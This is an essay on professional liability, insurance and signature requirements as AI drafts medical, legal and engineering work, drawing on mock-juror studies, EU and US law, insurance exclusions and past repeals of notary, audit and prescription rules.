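A heavy penalty is unfair, and may not work, if it falls on someone who couldn't have prevented the error. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology's reputation.

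Elish's first example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator, and the operators relied on a misleading reading. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that clogged that morning.

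In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected. The two junior pilots, who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus had known of the sensor problem and had begun replacing the part.

Elish wrote about public blame, not legal liability, but both can fall on the same person. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognize her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver, who had been looking down, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

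Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine to give patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. The technician's screen had indicated that the machine had not delivered the dose. Investigators had spent months on the cause before the accidents became widely known.

A doctor who approves AI drafts all day is like the safety driver, because she must stay alert for rare errors and her name is on the result. Defenders of signature requirements can reply that she has more power than a driver, since she can refuse to sign, charge more for a proper review, or demand a better tool, and the seller needs a signature where the law requires one. This is a good answer for an engineer with her own practice and several clients, but a much weaker one for an employee whom a manager can replace with a faster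 signer. When the Wells Fargo manager had her staff verify affidavits, her superiors stopped her within days.

A signer also can't set a fair price for the risk if the seller won't disclose how often its software makes mistakes. Making employers and developers share the liability would give them a reason to disclose those errors and to allow time for review.

### The risk of following AI and of ignoring it

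At first, the standard of care in malpractice cases favors the doctor who ignores unusual advice from AI. If a doctor follows an AI's recommendation for a dose well outside the guidelines and the patient is harmed, she will have trouble showing that her colleagues would have agreed with the dose.

But the standard can change. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Malpractice courts have traditionally given more weight to custom, but once most radiologists use AI, or once it is plainly better at finding a certain disease, a patient could argue that working without it was careless.

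Researchers have tested how people judge doctors who use AI. In March 2020, Kevin Tobia and colleagues recruited 2,000 Americans for *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* and had each read about a cancer patient whose doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommended dose. For *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Physicians' views are especially relevant in Germany because courts there rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas American juries choose between experts hired by each side.

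The patient came to harm in every version. The American participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7.

| AI's advice | Doctor accepted it | Doctor rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| Nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 5.03 |

Doctors who rejected standard advice from the AI were judged least favorably, probably because they had gone against both the AI and ordinary practice. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, judgments of doctors who accepted it and doctors who rejected it were statistically equivalent. German physicians also judged it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it. The differences are modest, and the participants, who answered in 2023 and 2024, may have been less used to AI than a jury would be now.

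Radiologists appear to face a larger risk when they contradict an AI that turns out to be right. Michael Bernstein and colleagues described malpractice cases to more than 1,300 people acting as jurors. In one, a radiologist had missed a bleed in a stroke patient's brain. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the share who sided with the patient:

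| What the jurors learned about AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and sometimes misses others | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The last result is the most troubling for anyone who wants professionals to check AI independently. If a radiologist wrongly dismisses a bleed that the AI flagged, she faces a jury that knows about the flag. If she follows a false alarm, the patient has an unnecessary test but probably won't sue. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said that this encourages radiologists not to disagree with AI, and that patients have extra scans and anxiety as a result. Bernstein found that telling jurors the AI's error rate made them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradicted it.

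Having radiologists read a scan before the AI flags it, as well as after, may also reduce their perceived liability. In a follow-up experiment with 282 mock jurors, the AI again caught a bleed that the radiologist missed. When she read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, nearly 75% found that she had breached the duty of care, compared with 53% when she had also read it beforehand, according to Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026).

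If those percentages carried over to real trials, and the average award was the $344,197 above, the extra reading would save about $76,000 per trial. At $30 a scan, it would pay for itself if more than about one scan in 2,500 led to such a trial. Few scans do, since most cases settle, but a documented first reading could also strengthen the doctor's position in a settlement. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether reading twice would help when the AI also misses the problem.

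The radiologist was wrong in both versions, so jurors were rewarding evidence of care. This gives hospitals a reason to schedule a real first reading, which also protects against automation bias, but it could equally tempt them to record a two-second glance as a first reading.

### Suing the developer

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue AI developers. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to adopt it into national law. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by the software must prove a defect, harm and a link between the two, but not that the developer was careless. Bauer notes that courts can order companies to disclose evidence and may presume a defect or its link to the harm where technical complexity makes proof too difficult.

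Another party's mistake also does not reduce what the developer owes the victim. A patient harmed by a defective diagnostic system could therefore recover in full from its developer even if a doctor had signed the diagnosis. But the directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, not purely financial losses, so a client who loses a lawsuit because of invented citations would still have to sue the lawyer.

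A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people prove negligence claims involving AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in February 2025. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) says the proposal left out systems in which a human played a role, which would have given companies an incentive to give someone a nominal role. The paper sees a similar problem in EU privacy law, which gives people certain rights only when a decision is based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's top court narrowed that gap by ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. Without such a limit, a law meant to encourage human review can reward companies for getting a signature from someone who has no say in the decision.

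US courts have settled little about who pays when a professional approves an AI's mistake. In 2020 *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of the law in the UK and Ireland, described courts as reluctant to hold the developers of medical AI liable. In the United States, a drug maker can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, and an AI company could also claim this protection when a doctor supervises its product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against Character.AI over a companion chatbot proceed, but that case involved no professional.

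Lawsuits involving AI rose 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Arthur J. Gallagher cited in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Most were about issues such as copyright, privacy, discrimination and statements to investors, so the increase is weak evidence about malpractice.

### What insurers exclude

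Most professionals have insurance that would cover a large malpractice award. Until recently, their policies rarely mentioned AI, and insurers covered many AI-related losses without having planned to.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms, introduced three exclusions for generative AI. They apply to general liability insurance, which covers accidents such as a customer's fall. A separate policy, called professional liability or errors and omissions insurance, usually covers professional mistakes. The insurer Berkley has written a much broader exclusion for that market.

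| Exclusion | Insurance it applies to | Losses excluded if they arise from AI |
|---|---|---|
| ISO CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| ISO CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| ISO CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Professional liability, directors and officers, fiduciary | Any use or development of AI, including failure to spot AI content from someone else |

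ISO's definition covers any trained system "with the ability to create content or responses," as quoted in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from Big "I". If a deck collapsed because of an AI-drafted design, the builder's general policy might therefore exclude the claim while the engineer's professional policy still paid. Under Berkley's wording, the engineer could lose coverage too, even if a subcontractor had used AI without telling her.

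Insurers don't have to adopt ISO's forms. Insurance Journal reported that, as of July, an executive who helped write the forms didn't know how many insurers had adopted them, and no leading court case had tested an AI exclusion. Courts generally read exclusions narrowly. United Policyholders' *Policyholders should negotiate to limit AI exclusions at renewal* argues that courts may refuse to enforce an exclusion that would eliminate the cover a professional had bought.

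Sources differ on how professional liability policies treat AI. The broker Willis found that between January 2025 and January 2026 insurers went from not mentioning AI to either making express promises about it or excluding it absolutely (Insurance Business, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). Brokers have seen broad exclusions for law firms, architects and medical facilities, and the insurer Hamilton has used them since 2024 (Insurance Insider, *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks*). Yet the vast majority of law firms' policies have no express AI exclusion (IA Magazine, *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*). Willis may have been describing insurers' new wording, while many policies in force still used the old wording.

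By November, Lucas was warning that exclusions were spreading in both general and professional policies and that most clients hadn't checked theirs (*Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, 2026). Erin Kenneally made a similar claim in an interview with Hinton (*AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, 2026), though her company sells risk evidence to insurers. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty," according to Saini (*Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026).

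An insurance exclusion for AI-assisted work gives a signer more reason to read what she signs, because she has to pay for her own mistakes. But she can lose only what she owns, which limits that incentive and may leave an injured patient or client with very little.

### What insurers ask, and what they will cover

Insurers that keep covering AI want to know how professionals use it. A 2026 survey of 13 legal malpractice insurers by the broker EPIC found that claims involving AI had begun to appear and that many insurers were already asking extra questions about AI use (Insurance Business' *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*). Most planned to raise rates, though not only because of AI, since 11 of the 13 reported materially higher defense costs (Insurance Business' *AI claims reach legal malpractice market*).

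The owner of one British law firm told the Law Gazette, "I couldn't believe the number of questions" about AI on that year's insurance renewal form. The insurer asked about the firm's policies, its risk plans and what staff did with AI. Such questions are particularly important for solicitors in England and Wales, whose regulator requires them to carry insurance on minimum terms and permits only certain exclusions. An insurer there can't exclude every mistake involving AI, so it has to judge which firms are careful before it sets a price.

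Some insurers now cover AI explicitly. CFC is adding this cover to professional liability, technology and cyber policies. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold insurance that pays when an AI system performs worse than its maker promised. In 2025, the startup Armilla began offering cover for AI errors through Lloyd's of London. Doctronic's malpractice policy for its prescribing AI is part of the same small market.

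Insurers find it hard to price cover for AI errors. The Geneva Association, an insurance research group, cites two reasons, which are that possible losses are very large and that customers know more about their own risks than insurers do. It also found that heavier users of generative AI, and firms that had already had serious incidents, were more interested in buying insurance. If mostly risky firms buy, prices rise and careful firms may drop out. One faulty AI update could also cause the same mistake at thousands of insured firms on the same day, whereas human errors usually happen independently. Browne Jacobson's *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage* points out that professional claims often arrive years after the work. Low claims today may therefore be weak evidence that current practice is safe.

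### Whether insurers could require a signature

Even if a state waives a signature requirement, an insurer could refuse to cover unsigned work, charge more for it, or make a licensed person's approval a condition of the policy. In an early sign of this, IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* quotes a specialist who has begun to see insurers look for human involvement in AI-assisted messages to clients, along with logs and audits of AI output. These aren't yet general requirements for a professional's signature.

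Insurers could enforce such a condition better than a licensing board that waits for complaints. They can demand records before renewing a policy, compare claims from hundreds of firms, and offer a discount to firms that give reviewers enough time. But if an insurer discovers only after an injury that nobody read the document, and refuses to pay, the patient may go uncompensated because of the signer's failure. Regular inspections and higher premiums would avoid that. A firm that finds the terms too strict could choose another insurer or, where the law allows, operate without insurance.

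Insurers also care about harm only to the extent that they might have to pay for it. If a company's terms prevent patients from suing, its insurer gains little from human review, even if it would greatly benefit patients.

In the radiology example, careful review cost $300,000 a month and saved $516,000 in claims, so an insurer and a hospital could both gain by agreeing to it. If better software cut serious errors from 2% to 0.2%, and review still caught three-quarters of them, the monthly saving in claims would fall to about $52,000. The insurer would then probably prefer an automated second check, with a doctor reading a sample. It might still want a doctor's signature on every report if jurors punished hospitals that let software decide alone, even if the signature no longer made patients much safer.

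## Signature requirements dropped, kept and added by lawmakers, 1976 to 2026

Over the past 50 years lawmakers have dropped or narrowed several signature requirements, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. Since 2024 they have also added some because of AI. Insurers may keep asking for a signature after the law stops requiring one, much as some British lenders still ask small companies for audited accounts.

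### Affidavits without a notary

Until 1976, anyone giving written evidence in an American federal case usually had to swear to it before a notary. The House Judiciary Committee considered this inconvenient, especially outside office hours. A signer abroad also needed papers to prove that the foreign official administering the oath had authority and that the seal was genuine. The committee voted 30 to 0 for a bill that let people sign a dated statement "under penalty of perjury" instead, and knew of no opposition. President Gerald Ford signed the bill that October, and it became 28 U.S.C. 1746.

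In a letter in the White House file on the bill, *H.R. 15531* (Cannon, 1976), the Justice Department argued that notarizing a statement made it no more reliable than an express warning about perjury did. Americans already signed their income tax returns under that warning, and California had accepted unsworn declarations for nearly 20 years.

Nobody appears to have measured whether people lied more after the change. Prosecutors can still charge a false declaration as perjury, according to the Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases -- 28 USC 1746 Declarations*. The change mainly removed the notary's check on identity, which the robo-signing cases suggest was often of little use.

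Lawmakers kept the notary requirement where an impostor could do more damage. The federal law doesn't cover depositions or oaths of office. The Uniform Law Commission's similar 2016 model act for state courts excludes declarations meant for the land records. Homeowners therefore generally still need a notary to sell a house, though many courts accept their evidence about it without one.

### Britain's shrinking audit requirement

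Until 1994, nearly every British company needed an auditor's signature on its annual accounts. *The Companies Act 1985 (Audit Exemption) Regulations 1994* exempted companies with a turnover of up to £90,000. Companies with a turnover of up to £350,000 could replace the audit with an accountant's signed report confirming that the accounts matched the company's records. The government dropped this option in 1997 as unworkable, according to Accountancy Age's *Coming clean company audits*.

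The turnover limit then rose to £1 million in 2000, £5.6 million in 2004, £6.5 million in 2008, £10.2 million in 2016 and £15 million for financial years beginning on or after April 6, 2025. British prices only about doubled between 1994 and 2025. Public companies, banks and insurers still need audits, and under the original rules shareholders with a tenth of the shares could demand one.

Ministers mainly wanted to save companies money. The Department for Business and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Companies (Accounts and Reports) (Amendment and Transitional Provision)* (2024) also says inflation had pushed thousands of companies into stricter categories than Parliament had intended. The department expected the latest change to reclassify 14,000 medium-sized businesses as small.

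In 2015 the exemption saved British companies about £4.6 billion, according to ICF International's *The impact of exempting small companies from statutory audit*, a study for the government. The calculation was:

Total saving = exempt companies × share reporting savings × average saving

About 1.8 million companies had unaudited accounts. In a telephone survey, 65% of exempt companies said they had benefited, and 98% of those said they had saved money, on average £3,960 a year. Applying this small survey's average to more than a million businesses, many of them tiny, probably overestimates the total saving. At the savings per company that the government forecast for earlier increases, adjusted for inflation, the total for 2015 would be roughly £3 billion. Ministers expected the 2000 increase to save 150,000 companies £180 million a year, or £1,200 each, according to Accountancy Age's *No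 respite from audit headache for Byers*. They expected the 2004 increase to save 69,000 companies £94 million, or about £1,360 each (Hansard's *HC Deb 19 November 2003 vol 413 c995W* (2003)).

Only two of the companies ICF International surveyed reported a bad effect, one on its credit score and one on its ability to borrow. But the survey didn't include those most likely to suffer from false accounts, such as suppliers, lenders and the tax authority.

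Government auditors in Sweden and Denmark looked more closely at tax. Sweden let its smallest limited companies drop the audit in 2010. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Abolition of audit obligation for small limited companies* (2017) concluded that the reform had brought few benefits, increased the risk of tax evasion and made economic crime harder to fight. The office wanted the audit requirement back, but Sweden kept the exemption.

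In 2012, Denmark exempted small holding companies, which own shares in other companies, from the statutory audit. The tax ministry had warned that the change could significantly weaken compliance. *Relief of the statutory audit obligation* (2019), by the national audit office Rigsrevisionen, reports that companies without an independent accountant had more errors in their accounts, but that small holding companies paid their taxes equally well with or without an audit. That result is only mildly reassuring for other businesses, because a company that just holds shares has few chances to hide cash sales. Ministers had promised parliament an evaluation by 2016, but it didn't appear until 2018.

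Many companies kept an auditor's signature after the law stopped requiring it. When Britain changed its audit exemption criteria in 2012, about 44,700 more companies became eligible, but 70% of them still had an audit. Among all the audited companies in ICF International's survey, 17% said they were meeting lenders' requirements, while 16% hadn't realized they could stop. Those that hadn't realized would presumably drop the audit once told. Lenders' demand is more durable because banks benefit directly from accurate accounts when deciding on loans.

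### Medicines on open sale

The 1951 law that created the modern prescription requirement also let the FDA lift it from a drug when patients could use the drug safely on their own. The agency did this for ibuprofen in 1984 and for nicotine gum and patches in 1996.

The nicotine products show why sales are a poor measure of success. Saul Shiffman and colleagues (1997) estimated that use rose 152% in the first year and that the change would produce more than 100,000 additional former smokers a year. In a study of Massachusetts smokers, Anne Thorndike and colleagues (2002) found no significant increase in the share who used the products when trying to quit, or in the share who succeeded. The makers advertised heavily once customers could buy the products without a prescription, and some buyers may have used them without quitting.

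A drug's manufacturer may want to keep the requirement for a prescriber's signature. In 1998 the health insurer WellPoint asked the FDA to allow over-the-counter sale of the allergy drug Claritin, which would have spared the insurer much of the drug's cost. The manufacturer objected but changed its mind as its patent protection ran out, and the FDA approved the switch in 2002.

In 2023 the FDA approved Opill, the first daily birth control pill that Americans could buy without a prescription. Agency staff worried that women with a history of breast cancer might not realize they shouldn't take it, but an advisory panel voted 17 to 0 in favor. The American Medical Association and the main society of obstetricians backed the change, although their members would lose some visits.

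In 2006 Oregon began to require a prescription for pseudoephedrine, an ordinary cold medicine that criminals used to make methamphetamine. The number of illegal laboratories fell steeply, but it also fell in neighboring states without the rule. Oregon dropped the requirement in 2022.

A federal rule from December 2024 lets software take over part of the prescriber's role. A company may now sell a drug without a prescription if each customer first passes a test, such as a questionnaire in an app. Steven Nissen and colleagues (2024) tried this with rosuvastatin, a cholesterol drug, in a study that its maker sponsored. The software's first decision on whether a person should take the drug agreed with a clinician's about 91% of the time. Unlike Utah's waiver, this route doesn't require anyone to treat software as a prescriber, because the drug no longer needs a prescription. But the FDA must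 approve each product, which is much slower than adding drugs to a list in a state contract.

### Software that reads eye scans

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, often without early symptoms, so patients need regular eye exams. An FDA official said in 2018 that about half of them did not see an eye doctor each year, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*. That April the agency authorized IDx-DR, which analyzes retinal photographs taken in an ordinary clinic. It was the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image, as reported in Reuters' *U.S. FDA approves AI device to detect diabetic eye disease* (2018).

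In a trial with 900 patients, the software detected 87.2% of the cases it was looking for and correctly cleared 90.7% of the other patients. Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 have the disease:

| | Eye doctor who never makes a mistake, but sees only half the patients | Software that examines all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 50 | 87 |
| Cases missed | 50 | 13 |
| Healthy people sent to a specialist | 0 | 84 |

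The software is less accurate than a specialist but finds more disease, because it reaches people who would otherwise not be examined. This advantage disappears if a specialist also sees everyone. The software also checks for only one condition, while an eye doctor might notice others, such as glaucoma.

Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, tested the effect on access. They randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI examination at their regular clinic or to the usual referral. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 22% of the referral group. Of those the AI flagged, 64% then saw an eye specialist. One of the researchers worked for the software's maker, but it is easy to verify whether an examination was completed.

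Adults may benefit too. According to a University of Wisconsin summary, a study of 3,745 patients at Johns Hopkins clinics linked the software to more specialist visits by African Americans, who are less likely to have yearly examinations. The patients weren't randomly assigned, so other differences between clinics could explain part of the result.

Even so, clinics adopted the technology slowly. Fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had an AI screening between 2019 and 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*, although a billing code for it had existed since 2021. A clinic still has to buy a camera, train someone to use it, and find a specialist for the patients the AI flags.

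The manufacturer also accepts liability for the software's results by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. A patient whose disease the software misses can therefore seek compensation from the company, even though no doctor read the scan. Doctronic, by contrast, tried to avoid liability in its early terms in Utah.

### Human review of insurance denials and therapy

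Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. An insurer may use AI in its review, but the tool must take account of the patient's own history and circumstances and can't rely solely on data about groups. Regulators may inspect the tool. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the bill.

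The law doesn't require a human to approve a claim. This is sensible because a patient can appeal a wrong denial but is unlikely to complain about a wrong approval, and the insurer has its own reasons to avoid overpaying.

Other states have written similar rules, with important differences in wording.

| Law | Rule on denials | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | A qualified professional must make the decision | January 2025 |
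| Texas SB 815 | An automated system may not make the decision, wholly or partly | September 2025 |
| Nebraska LB 77 | AI may not be the sole basis for the decision | January 2026 |
| Arizona HB 2175 | A medical director must review each denial personally and use independent judgment | July 2026 |

A doctor approved every denial made through Cigna's PxDx system, taking an average of 1.2 seconds each. An insurer could argue that this review satisfied Nebraska's rule, though Arizona's wording would make that argument much harder. None of the four laws sets a minimum review time or limits how many denials a doctor may sign in a day, so a regulator would have to obtain the insurer's records to prove a violation.

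State insurance laws also generally don't apply to health plans in which the employer pays workers' medical claims itself. These plans covered about 63% of Americans with insurance through their work in 2024, according to the health research group KFF. No one appears to have published a comparison of denials before and after the laws took effect, so it is too early to know whether the laws have changed much for the patients they do cover.

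Illinois went further in August 2025, when it restricted AI in psychotherapy. AI may not conduct therapy with a client or make therapeutic decisions, and a licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Therapists may still use it for notes and scheduling. A violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Legislators acted after chatbots gave dangerous advice to people in distress.

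The ban could also keep people from something that helps them. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) split 210 adults with mental health symptoms between a purpose-built therapy chatbot and a waiting list. Among chatbot users with depression, depression symptoms fell by an average of 51%, considerably more than on the waiting list. Researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, so the trial is evidence for a supervised chatbot. Illinois doesn't allow even a supervised chatbot, because a therapist's approval covers only the plan, not the chatbot's conversation with the client. Utah passed a milder rule the same year, which requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts what they do with users' data.

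### Europe's oversight duty and its postponement

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Article 14 requires developers to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to trained people with enough authority. According to Bauer, under draft guidelines from the European Commission, having a person review a system's output before a decision doesn't exempt the system from the high-risk category if that person can't overturn the result.

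These articles mostly don't require a signature. An employer could comply without having a person approve each rejected application, as long as someone competent could intervene. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, which identifies people from a distance by their face or another trait. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border work. This check resembles the two sign-offs on an audit, and could fail in the same way if both reviewers just accept what is on the screen.

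The oversight duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but on July 24 the EU published an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, that postponed them (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)). The new date is December 2, 2027 for uses such as employment, education and credit (National Law Review), and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The technical standards that companies needed to comply weren't ready. The delay doesn't weaken the duties, but it gives companies at least 16 more months to build their routines without them, and a second delay will be easier to justify.

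### Licensing the machine or its operator

A few proposals would keep the licensing requirement and let software meet it. The federal Healthy Technology Act (H.R. 238), which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would change the Durham-Humphrey Amendment so that a practitioner "licensed by law" includes AI. A state statute would have to authorize the software to prescribe, and the FDA would have to clear or approve it. Schweikert introduced a similar bill in 2023. The current one will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

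Doctronic might not qualify even if the bill passed. Utah authorized it by contract, not by statute, and Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The bill also doesn't change the Controlled Substances Act, so software still couldn't sign prescriptions for opioids or stimulants. Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced their own bills to license AI medical services.

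Several academics would regulate such systems more like clinicians than like devices. David Blumenthal and Bakul Patel made the case in 2024, and Eric Bressman and three colleagues developed it in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025). A new system would pass examinations, work under supervision, and then practice within a defined scope, as a young doctor does. Mesko (2026), in *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, adds that it would need trials in real patients and clear rules on liability. He expects permission for narrow uses first, and thinks broad prescribing may be a decade away. Utah's acne trial is already one such narrow use, since the AI can choose only from a fixed list of creams and other topical treatments.

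Disciplining a licensed system would differ from disciplining a doctor. Suspending one careless doctor leaves her colleagues at work, but suspending a system's license would stop every copy, and thousands of patients might lose access to care overnight. A regulator could hesitate to do that for an error that would have ended a doctor's career. The company may also update the software every few weeks, so the version that passed the examination might no longer exist, and a board would have to decide which changes require a new test. However, once a company fixes a mistake, the correction reaches every copy, whereas disciplining one doctor does not correct all the others.

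England has instead licensed the firm that operates the AI. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority announced that it had authorized Garfield.Law, which uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. The software drafts letters and court papers, with prices starting at £2 for a polite reminder. It needs the client's approval before each step, and it does not propose case law, where invented citations are most likely. The firm must carry the usual insurance, and named solicitors are accountable for everything it produces.

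One of the founders, the lawyer Philip Young, planned to check every document at first and later only a sample. Unlike the doctors named on Utah's automated renewals, Young stays responsible for the documents he doesn't read, so he has a strong reason to choose the sample size carefully. This arrangement works for small debts, where a mistake costs at most a few thousand pounds and Young can limit what the software does. It would be harsh on an employed solicitor who had no say in the sample size or the software's limits.

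### Law, cost and professional income

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy because organizations and laws change much more slowly than software. They expect safety concerns to slow adoption further in high-stakes work, and they expect more and more human jobs to consist of controlling AI. If they are right, professionals will continue to sign off on work for a long time.

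The eye software is good evidence that change is slow. The FDA removed the need for a specialist's reading in 2018, but five years later few patients had been screened without one. Most newly exempt British companies also kept their audits. Both examples are about people's habits, though, and the legal requirement itself can disappear much faster. Congress dropped the notary from federal declarations without much opposition, and Utah waived the requirement for a doctor's decision through a contract that the medical board hadn't seen. Liability doesn't necessarily preserve the signature requirement either. If a company with enough money accepts liability, as the maker of the eye software did, a patient can sue without a doctor's name on the result.

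Others expect signatures to disappear wherever AI performs well and professionals are expensive or scarce. Richard and Daniel Susskind made an early version of this argument in *The Future of the Professions* (2015), predicting that people would come to prefer affordable machines to experts they couldn't reach. Cost or access was a stated reason for every removal described here, except perhaps Oregon's. A machine's good performance was a reason only for the removal involving eye scans, and the strongest argument there was that half the patients had no examination.

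This makes some signature requirements much more vulnerable to repeal than others. A $4 renewal can replace a doctor's visit that costs many times as much, so patients have a reason to want the change. If an engineer charges $2,000 to review and seal the structural drawings for a $400,000 house, abolishing the requirement would save the buyer only half of one percent of the price, and the neighbors and later owners would carry part of the risk. None of the requirements removed here covered a document in which an error could kill dozens of strangers at once.

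Economists who study licensing offer professional self-interest as an explanation for why signature requirements survive. Milton Friedman argued in 1962 that professions use licenses to keep out competitors and raise their own incomes. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger (2013) found that 29% of American workers needed a government license, and that these workers earned about 18% more than similar workers without one. Some of that difference may reflect skills the researchers couldn't observe. Kleiner and colleagues (2016) compared states before and after they let nurse practitioners prescribe more independently. Under stricter rules, a routine child health visit cost 3% to 16% more, and the researchers found no difference in infant deaths or malpractice premiums.

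In 2015, the US Supreme Court held that North Carolina's dental board was not automatically exempt from competition law. Most of the board's members were practicing dentists, and it had ordered people without a dental license, who charged less than dentists, to stop whitening teeth.

But professions haven't always fought to keep signature requirements. A vice president of the English accountants' institute called the small-company audit an "unnecessary burden," even though the institute's smaller member firms stood to lose work. Accountancy Age's *Further threshold rises to stir up audit community* later described the 2004 increase as a potential nightmare for those firms. Doctors supported making Opill available without a prescription. In both cases the signature probably earned the profession's most influential members little, which fits the economists' theory. But almost any outcome would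 fit that theory if one can choose afterward whose income mattered.

Licensing can also save lives. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) studied American states that began to license midwives in the early 20th century, and found that deaths among mothers fell by roughly 7%. Many midwives at the time had no formal training, so licensing screened out people who lacked basic knowledge. The gain from a doctor's signature on a renewal prepared by a good AI system could be much smaller.

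When the California Medical Association sponsors a law that reserves coverage denials for doctors, it protects both patients and its members' jobs. It would make the same arguments whichever mattered more to it, so a better test of motive is whether a profession accepts a safeguard that doesn't require its members' work. For example, income would become a more plausible motive if Utah's medical board still objected to Doctronic's software after the software could read laboratory results and an independent trial had found its prescription renewals as safe as doctors'.

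Licensing AI systems wouldn't remove this problem. If a system needed years of trials and a separate license in every state, only the largest companies could afford to apply. Those companies would then have the same reason as North Carolina's dentists to ask for strict rules against cheaper competitors.
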